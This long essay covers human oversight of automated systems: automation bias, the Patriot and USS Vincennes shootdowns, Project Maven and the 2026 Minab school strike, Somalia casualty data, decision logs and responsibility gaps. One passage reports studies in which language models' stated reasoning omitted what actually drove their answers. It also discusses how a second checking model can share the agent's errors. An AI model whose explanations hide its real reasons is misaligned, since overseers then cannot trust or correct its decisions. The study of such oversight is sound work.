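The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. People lose skills they don't use, so someone who has only watched for years will be slower and less accurate at the controls, and will know less about how the plant responds. Failures tend to be the hardest situations, so the person needs more skill than before, despite getting less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant bring skills from manual control that their successors will never have had the chance to learn.

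Suppose five engineers handle 200 incidents a year, or 40 each. If an agent takes over 95% of them, each engineer handles two a year, and those two are probably the ones the agent couldn't solve. A new engineer would need 20 years to handle as many incidents as engineers used to handle in one.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the systems in each experiment by how much of the work they automated. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The effect was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was then −0.90, although that figure seems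 to come from only two experiments. This would support letting an agent diagnose a fault while an engineer decides what to do about it.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, mostly in simple laboratory tasks. They find little sign of the predicted effects in the other four experiments or in their own study of licensed nuclear operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and again concluded that there was no trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that the simulator study wasn't a proper test.

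Both sides have little evidence on experts taking over after a failure. Only one of the five studies Jamieson and Skraaning list reports a result on this, an experiment with air traffic controllers that found no effect. Laboratory sessions are too short to test Bainbridge's concern about years without practice. An operator would be unwise to assume that experienced staff will keep their skills without using them.

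### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explaining the agent's reasoning to supervisors has mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This supports linking each request to its readings, as recommended earlier, and also showing the time of each measurement, so that an engineer who sees that the flow reading is six hours old knows what to check first. Slides from NASA also recommend transparency as a way to reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. The case for showing measurement times rests more on reasoning than on experiments, but showing them takes little effort.

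There is better evidence for asking the engineer for a judgement before showing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The medical experts and the people identifying aircraft also answered first, though, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one, so it doesn't eliminate over-reliance. It also takes longer, because the engineer has to investigate the alarm from the beginning, so it suits irreversible actions and a random sample of the others. Recording the engineer's answers before and after seeing the agent's shows how often the agent changes the engineer's mind, and whether the change was an improvement.

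Planting errors among the proposals that reviewers check makes mistakes less rare, which may help reviewers catch them. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and that people who practise with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 real proposals a week, one of them wrong. Adding four planted errors raises the share of wrong proposals from 5% to 21%. Planted errors also let the operator measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers reject 42 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 70% (95% confidence interval about 57% to 80%). The software must block any planted action that a reviewer approves. The operator should also track how many correct proposals reviewers reject, because people who expect a trick may become too suspicious.

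Evidence strongly supports rotating supervisors who have to watch continuously. Performance recovered fully after Mackworth's half-hour break, and *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Mackworth also found that feedback on performance helped, but urging people to pay attention did not. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work takes two people for each screen, which doubles the labor needed unless the other work is also useful. Each handover also needs a short briefing, or the new supervisor may miss a problem that was already developing.

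Skitka's second experiment tested whether adding a second person at the same screen reduced errors, comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. Pairs followed just as many wrong instructions from the aid and missed just as many events that it failed to announce. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have been more useful. Displaying the word "verify" beside each instruction did not help either, and neither did telling students in training that they must check the aid. Explaining automation bias during training helped only partly. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

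Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors need manual practice, though these experiments don't show how much is enough. If the five engineers took back one in ten of the agent's 190 incidents, each would handle about six a year instead of two. Simulated failures can add practice with rare and dangerous cases. Keeping one decision in human hands may also help people stay engaged. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports a simulated flight experiment in which pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the computer did everything.

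A second model can check every proposal at any hour without getting bored, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it catches 70% of ordinary mistakes but none that come from a false assumption both models share. If half the agent's mistakes come from such an assumption, the second model catches only 35% of all mistakes. Giving it different evidence, such as readings from another sensor, helps more than asking it to reread the agent's explanation. A model that checks a tool's output could also accept that output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* tests for this in language models that use scanning software to look for security flaws, and also tests some of the remedies that researchers have tried on people. A second model is most useful for rejecting bad proposals before they reach a person. If it can also approve proposals, the operator has removed human review for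 those actions and should judge the two models together as one agent.

### When review does more harm than good

Some human interventions make things worse. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's computer's correct identification of the plane. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people overrode accurate output because they distrusted the machine or were overconfident in their own judgment.

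It is harder to say how often this happens. Kahn and colleagues looked at all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and classed 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. These figures probably include many rounds in which the person had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The advice was correct about half the time, and the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so correct advice should have contradicted them in only about 12% of rounds.

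Even a low rate of mistaken rejections matters when most proposals are right. Suppose reviewers stop 60% of wrong actions and mistakenly reject 6% of correct ones. This is how 1,000 proposals would turn out:

| Agent's accuracy | Wrong actions stopped | Correct actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 |
| 95% | 30 | 57 |
| 99% | 6 | 59 |

Reviewing the 90% agent's actions is worthwhile if a wrong action costs about as much as a mistaken rejection. For the 99% agent, a wrong action has to cost about ten times as much as a mistaken rejection, even before counting reviewers' wages and the cost of delay. Reviewers may also get worse as the agent improves. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

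This is a good argument against reviewing every small, reversible action, and the earlier calculation of when to ask also showed that waiting for review can do more harm than the review prevents. The argument is weaker when an action could injure someone or destroy an asset, because one wrong action can do far more harm than ten unnecessary delays. It also assumes that the agent's accuracy stays the same. A broken sensor or a software update could suddenly make an agent that was 99% accurate much less so, and people who had stopped reviewing its work might be slow to notice.

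One compromise is to ask for a person's judgement only when the agent is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software proposes a set of possible answers that includes the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, this made the joint decisions of people and software more accurate. For the chiller, "clogged strainer" alone might lead to an automatic work order, while "clogged strainer or faulty flow meter" would go to an engineer. But the 95% is an average over all cases, and the single-answer cases may be right less often. Nobody would review those mistakes, so the operator should also check a random sample of single-answer cases.

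## Military tracking and targeting

Armed forces use monitoring agents to find and follow objects they may later attack. The steps resemble those for monitoring a chiller or a server, but the objects' owners often try to hide them. Armed forces keep most records of their software's performance secret, so much of the evidence comes from leaks, outside counts of the dead, and the few inquiries governments have published.

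### From detection to damage assessment

Soldiers call the steps from finding an object to attacking it the "kill chain". This is a typical version, with the part that software can play in each step:

| Step | Question | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something there? | Mark vehicles, people or buildings in radar returns, images and video |
| Tracking | Is it the same object as before? | Link the observations into a track |
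| Identification | What is it, and whose side is it on? | Suggest a type, or read a radio reply from the object |
| Nomination | Should it go on the target list? | Suggest and rank targets |
| Approval | Is it lawful and worthwhile to attack? | Gather evidence for a commander |
| Strike | Which weapon, and when? | Match weapons to targets and guide them |
| Damage assessment | What did the weapon hit? | Compare images from before and after |

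In most US operations, software proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack. The main exceptions are missile defences, which may have to fire within seconds. Some have an automatic mode in which the operator has only a veto.

Even when software detects an object correctly, the decision to attack it can be wrong. During a US raid in Syria in October 2019 on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts what a survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR: he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press when the attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account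 is true, the mistake was in deciding who was in the vehicle, and a better detector wouldn't have prevented it.

Planned targets allow the most time for checking. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have image-recognition software compare new satellite pictures with old ones. For a moving target, the whole process may have to fit into a few minutes.

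### Patriot missiles and the USS Vincennes

Patriot is a US air-defence system whose software classifies aircraft and missiles from their radar tracks and can attack them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising these missiles had to cover many types from around the world and were so broad that the Tornado's flight path fitted them.

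In March 2003, during the Iraq War, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly when the battery queried it by radio, had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, in a separate incident, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

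The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot had done its main job well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were in the field, which created millions of opportunities for the software to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several mistakes. The board also found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control and a better picture of the surrounding airspace.

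The crew of the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an airliner on 3 July 1988 after misreading accurate data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing. But one crew member reported a transponder code that he associated with an F-14 fighter, and others reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

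Fogarty pointed to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an attack that the crew already expected. The equipment also made changes in altitude hard to follow. The large screens didn't show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display to find out whether the aircraft was climbing. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting the computer's correct identification, but in Fogarty's account the computer gave the correct altitude and speed, and the crew made the identification.

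Confusion over track numbers may also have contributed. The ships' shared data system had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and later analysts have suggested that it then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft descending far away. If so, anyone who looked up 4474 to check on the airliner would have got accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead.

These cases don't support a general rule about whether to trust people or software. An order to follow the computer might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crew did follow theirs. Both crews needed a quick way to test their conclusion against independent evidence. For the Patriot crew, this could have been tracks from other radars. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, had watched the same airliner and judged that it was no threat, but his view didn't change the outcome.

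### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to train image-recognition software on drone footage. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar, drone video and written intelligence in one program. Albergotti writes that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate the munitions and fuel for an attack. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

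Maven became much more important in 2026. In January the Pentagon adopted a strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, after the war with Iran began on 28 February, senior officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The deputy defence secretary also told Pentagon leaders that year that Maven would become a "program of record", which secures its place across the US military.

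The published figures on Maven's accuracy are old and cover only image recognition. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do much better. The figures also don't measure how often Maven nominates the wrong target, because many nominations start from a database entry rather than a new image.

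Reports disagree about what language models do in the system. Albergotti writes that models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. A New York Times report in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), says Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Part of the disagreement may be over wording, since a point of interest that software picks out of thousands of documents can easily become a target.

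### Why armed forces want speed

Speed is most useful against targets that move. Suppose a drone spots a missile launcher that can travel at 60 km/h in any direction. After ten minutes, it could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of π × 10², or about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is only π × 2², or about 13 square kilometres. Cutting the delay from ten minutes to two therefore makes the search area 25 times smaller. (A real launcher mostly keeps to roads, so both areas are upper limits.)

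A faster attack on a launcher can protect the people it would have fired at. It can also protect people nearby, because a crew that has watched the launcher continuously is less likely to confuse it with a civilian truck and may be able to use a smaller weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Albergotti compares military automation to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. He adds that automation allows more strikes, so even a lower error rate could lead to more deaths.

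Suppose planners prepare 100 targets by hand and 3% are wrong, and software lets them prepare 1,000 with 1% wrong. Each target is more likely to be correct, but the number of wrong targets rises from three to ten. Whether the change is worthwhile depends partly on whether the extra 900 targets were worth attacking. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued.

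The case for speed is also much weaker when the targets are buildings, because planners can check them before a war starts. If comparing a site with recent images takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours. That is about a month's work for three people, a small effort compared with the attack itself.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and teachers were waiting with the children for parents to collect them.

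Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials had earlier given two totals, 168 and at least 175, and a CNN report in Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died. In April the local prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156, including a fetus. A total close to 157 has the best support, because Airwars looked for independent evidence of each name.

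The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base, which US forces were attacking that morning. According to the New York Times report, a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite images also showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone, and that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used this outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike.

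The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, writes that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. People reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated the entry. This is a severe case of the data-age problem because each review could make the uncorrected entry look more current.

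Intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries against recent satellite images. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images for this target were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence was already there by then, and the analyst found enough evidence that year to raise a concern. Old images may therefore be only part of the explanation. Someone also needed to compare them with even older images and ask why the building now had its own entrances.

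The US had other chances to catch the mistake. Its targeting rules include an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm hadn't assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions that had reduced their role. ProPublica reports that Trump officials had sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths.

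Several layers of review offer much less protection when they all use the same information. Suppose five reviewers each catch 80% of wrong entries. If their errors are independent, about one wrong entry in 3,000 gets past all five. But if they all look only at the same database entry, they may make the same mistake, and as many as one in five could get through.

The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings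 from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to ask for a release date, and two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

### Did Maven contribute to the strike?

Early reports mostly blamed people. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were responsible, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had built the target lists. He argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. In April, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) placed the strike alongside two earlier US attacks on civilians in Afghanistan, in 2015 and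 2021.

Bloomberg's report in September described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted the system's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg didn't report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

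These accounts can all be true if people left the wrong entry in the database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and staff accepted the recommendation without finding the error. Bloomberg's sources had the advantage of speaking after investigators had submitted their findings, while the officials in March were describing a preliminary inquiry. But both groups spoke anonymously, and some of the people involved have an interest in blaming either the software or its users.

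The main uncertainty is whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The building was already labelled as a target, so planners working by hand might have chosen it too. But a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent image. The experiments on automation bias make it plausible that staff checked less because the software recommended the site, but they can't show that this happened at Minab. Better evidence would be a record of who reviewed the entry, for how long, and which images they opened.

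David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the person could still have relied too heavily on a recommendation.

Whether AI would have caught the error, as Albergotti claims, depends on what the military asks it to do. The software that compares satellite images could have helped, but reviewers normally requested that comparison only after noticing something odd. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing tasks. He says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

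One safeguard would compare every entry with public maps and recent images before Maven could recommend it as a target. The Decoder mentions a similar proposal from targeting experts. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 genuine military sites, analysts would have 50 extra sites to examine, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. The check wouldn't catch every school, since a building can change its use without changing its appearance, but the school at Minab had a visible sports field and appeared in Iranian business listings.

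Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the supply of people who can check targets has shrunk just as software has begun to produce more of them.

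### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike can't show whether AI generally makes attacks more or less dangerous to civilians. In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published Shabibi's attempt to answer this with data from Somalia. US forces began using Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

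| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes in the earlier period, a difference this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

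Other changes happened around the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the risk of each one, or both.

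The looser rules also make the comparison harder to interpret because they applied for about nine months of the "before" period. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would separate the two changes better, but it would involve even fewer strikes. The biggest gap is that the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. Some of the 153 strikes may not have involved Maven, and Shabibi accepts that firm conclusions about AI's role are close to impossible.

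The counts are disputed. US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167, counting only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting at least fair. Shabibi's comparison has a minimum of 104 deaths in just four years, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole period, so his analysis probably includes incidents with weaker evidence. Stephen Townsend, a US general who later led American forces in Africa, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' claims about the war in Iraq and Syria were often "unsupported by fact".

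The published analysis includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians, but the reply, as reported, gave no figures. Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

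### US rules and international talks

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires that weapons with full or partial autonomy allow the people in charge of them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The military must test such weapons in realistic conditions, and most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Systems like Patriot, which defend a place against sudden or heavy attack under an operator's supervision, are exempt from the senior review.

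The directive also does not directly cover decision-support software. It applies to weapons, including semi-autonomous ones that attack only the targets an operator has selected, whereas Maven recommends targets and leaves the attack to other systems. A cruise missile aimed at coordinates an officer had approved would therefore seem to satisfy the directive, even if the officer had looked only at Maven's recommendation. Other military rules and the law of war would still apply to that officer.

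Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued that this leaves an important gap. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that people often lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate had focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Those questions apply both to a missile battery that fires by itself and to a program that only suggests targets.

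Talks between the United States and China have produced broad statements but no detailed rules on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

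Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Because the talks work by consensus, any country can block a stronger agreement. According to Bot Mutiny, governments were still deciding in the third week of November 2026 whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might not cover Maven, because the definition under discussion applies only when a single system both selects and strikes a target.

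## Records, responsibility and the law

Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the decision to strike the school at Minab without the Pentagon's records. An agent's wrong decision in a factory or data centre can be just as hard to explain. Investigators need a detailed record of the decision and a way to divide responsibility among the people who built the agent, supplied its data, deployed it and approved its actions.

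### What to record

A decision log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a single decision. It needs to contain:

- the inputs, with the time of each measurement
- the version of the model and the instructions in force
- every tool call and its result
- the alternatives the agent considered, and how it tested them
- the recommendation
- what the approving person saw, and for how long
- the action, and whose credentials carried it out
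- the result

The log should store the readings themselves rather than links to a database that may later overwrite them. It should also include a short entry for every check that raised no alarm, since a missed fault would otherwise leave no record to investigate. The log takes little space. If each of the 209 daily alarms in the earlier fleet example produces a 200-kilobyte record, a year of alarm records comes to about 15 gigabytes.

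The agent should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, suggests blockchain-based audit trails in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). A simpler method is for each entry to include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one in the next entry. This can reveal tampering but can't show that an entry was accurate when it was written.

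### Reconstructing a wrongful pump shutdown

Suppose an agent at a chemical plant asks to stop Pump 12 at 2:14 one morning because a bearing is overheating. The supervisor approves, the pump stops, and the plant loses a batch worth $40,000. A technician then finds that the bearing is fine. This is an invented log of the decision:

| Field | What the log contains | What nobody could tell without it |
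|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Bearing at 94°C, measured at 20:05; normal flow, measured at 02:10 | Whether the temperature reading was current |
| Model and instructions | Same model as in testing; new instructions, three days old, without the previous ten-minute limit on data age | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one |
| Tool calls | A request for the "latest" temperature, which returned 94°C and no warning | Whether the agent ignored a warning or never received one |
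| Alternatives | "Faulty sensor", with no query to test it | Whether the agent ever considered the right explanation |
| Recommendation | "Stop Pump 12: bearing overheating" | Whether the supervisor approved what the agent had proposed |
| What the supervisor saw | "94°C" in red, with no time of measurement, for 11 seconds | Whether the supervisor could have noticed the error |
| Action | The agent stopped the pump after the approval, using its own credentials | Whether the approval came before the action |
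| Result | Bearing at 61°C at 02:50; undamaged | Whether the shutdown was a mistake |

An investigator can now explain most of what happened. The temperature reading was six hours old, the database returned it as the latest value, and the instructions no longer required the agent to check a reading's age. Inspecting the sensor explains the rest, because its cable had come loose at 20:05 and produced a false reading just before the signal stopped.

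Missing fields could lead the investigator to a wrong conclusion as well as an incomplete one. Without the old and new instructions, the investigator might blame the model for ignoring the age of its data. Without a copy of the screen, the supervisor might appear to have seen a six-hour-old timestamp and approved the shutdown anyway.

In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Bill Boothby (2026), a retired British air force lawyer, lists questions for the Minab inquiry that can help test any decision log. He asks which sources the planners considered, which they didn't and why, and whether any doubts reached the people who made the decision. A log of tool calls shows only which sources were considered. Even a perfect log of the targeting software wouldn't have included the analyst's 2019 note about the school, which was in a separate tool. Investigators also need a list of the sources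 that existed at the time. For Pump 12, that list would include a vibration sensor that the agent never checked.

### Why written reasons aren't proof

The agent might also have written that it recommended the shutdown because the bearing was hot and the flow suggested friction. This explanation is useful because an investigator can test it, but it isn't a record of what caused the recommendation. A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its recommendation, and the explanation can be plausible without mentioning what influenced the model.

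Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. These models are old, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

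People can sincerely give the wrong reasons for their own decisions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason. A supervisor may be similarly mistaken about why they approved a shutdown, which is one reason to record what was on the screen at the time.

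A better test of the agent's reasons is to rerun the decision with one input changed. Suppose the agent recommends stopping the pump in 19 of 20 reruns with the original data, 19 of 20 with a different flow reading, and 2 of 20 when it can see how old the temperature reading is. This would mean that the missing age strongly affected the recommendation, while the flow reading made no noticeable difference even though the agent cited it. Reruns need the original model, so the company should ask its supplier to keep old versions available. They show how the agent tends to behave, but they can't prove what caused a particular decision.

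### Dividing responsibility

Five parties could share responsibility for the shutdown, although one company may fill several of these roles.

| Party | What it controls | Its part in the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and the description of its limits | None, unless it hid a known weakness |
| Integrator | The agent's instructions, tools and screens | Removed the age limit and left the time off the screen |
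| Data owner | The accuracy and labelling of records | Presented an old value as the latest |
| Operator | The agent's authority, testing and staffing | Put new instructions into service without repeating the tests |
| Approving person | One decision | Approved without asking how old the reading was |

An investigator can judge each party by asking what it controlled, what it could have foreseen, and whether doing its job properly would have prevented the harm. The answers to all three count against the integrator. The data owner could have prevented the shutdown by returning "no data since 20:05". The operator could have found the problem by repeating its tests with an old reading.

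These shares of responsibility needn't add up to 100%. Several failures had to coincide to cause the shutdown, so correcting any one of them might have prevented it. One party's mistake doesn't excuse another's. Contracts can divide the $40,000 between companies, but each company still has to correct its own fault.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can, in principle, predict and control its behaviour. A manufacturer can predict and control a conventional machine, but a machine that learns from its surroundings may come to follow rules that nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

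Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, its commander neither ordered the attack nor could have predicted it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using this kind of weapon would be unethical.

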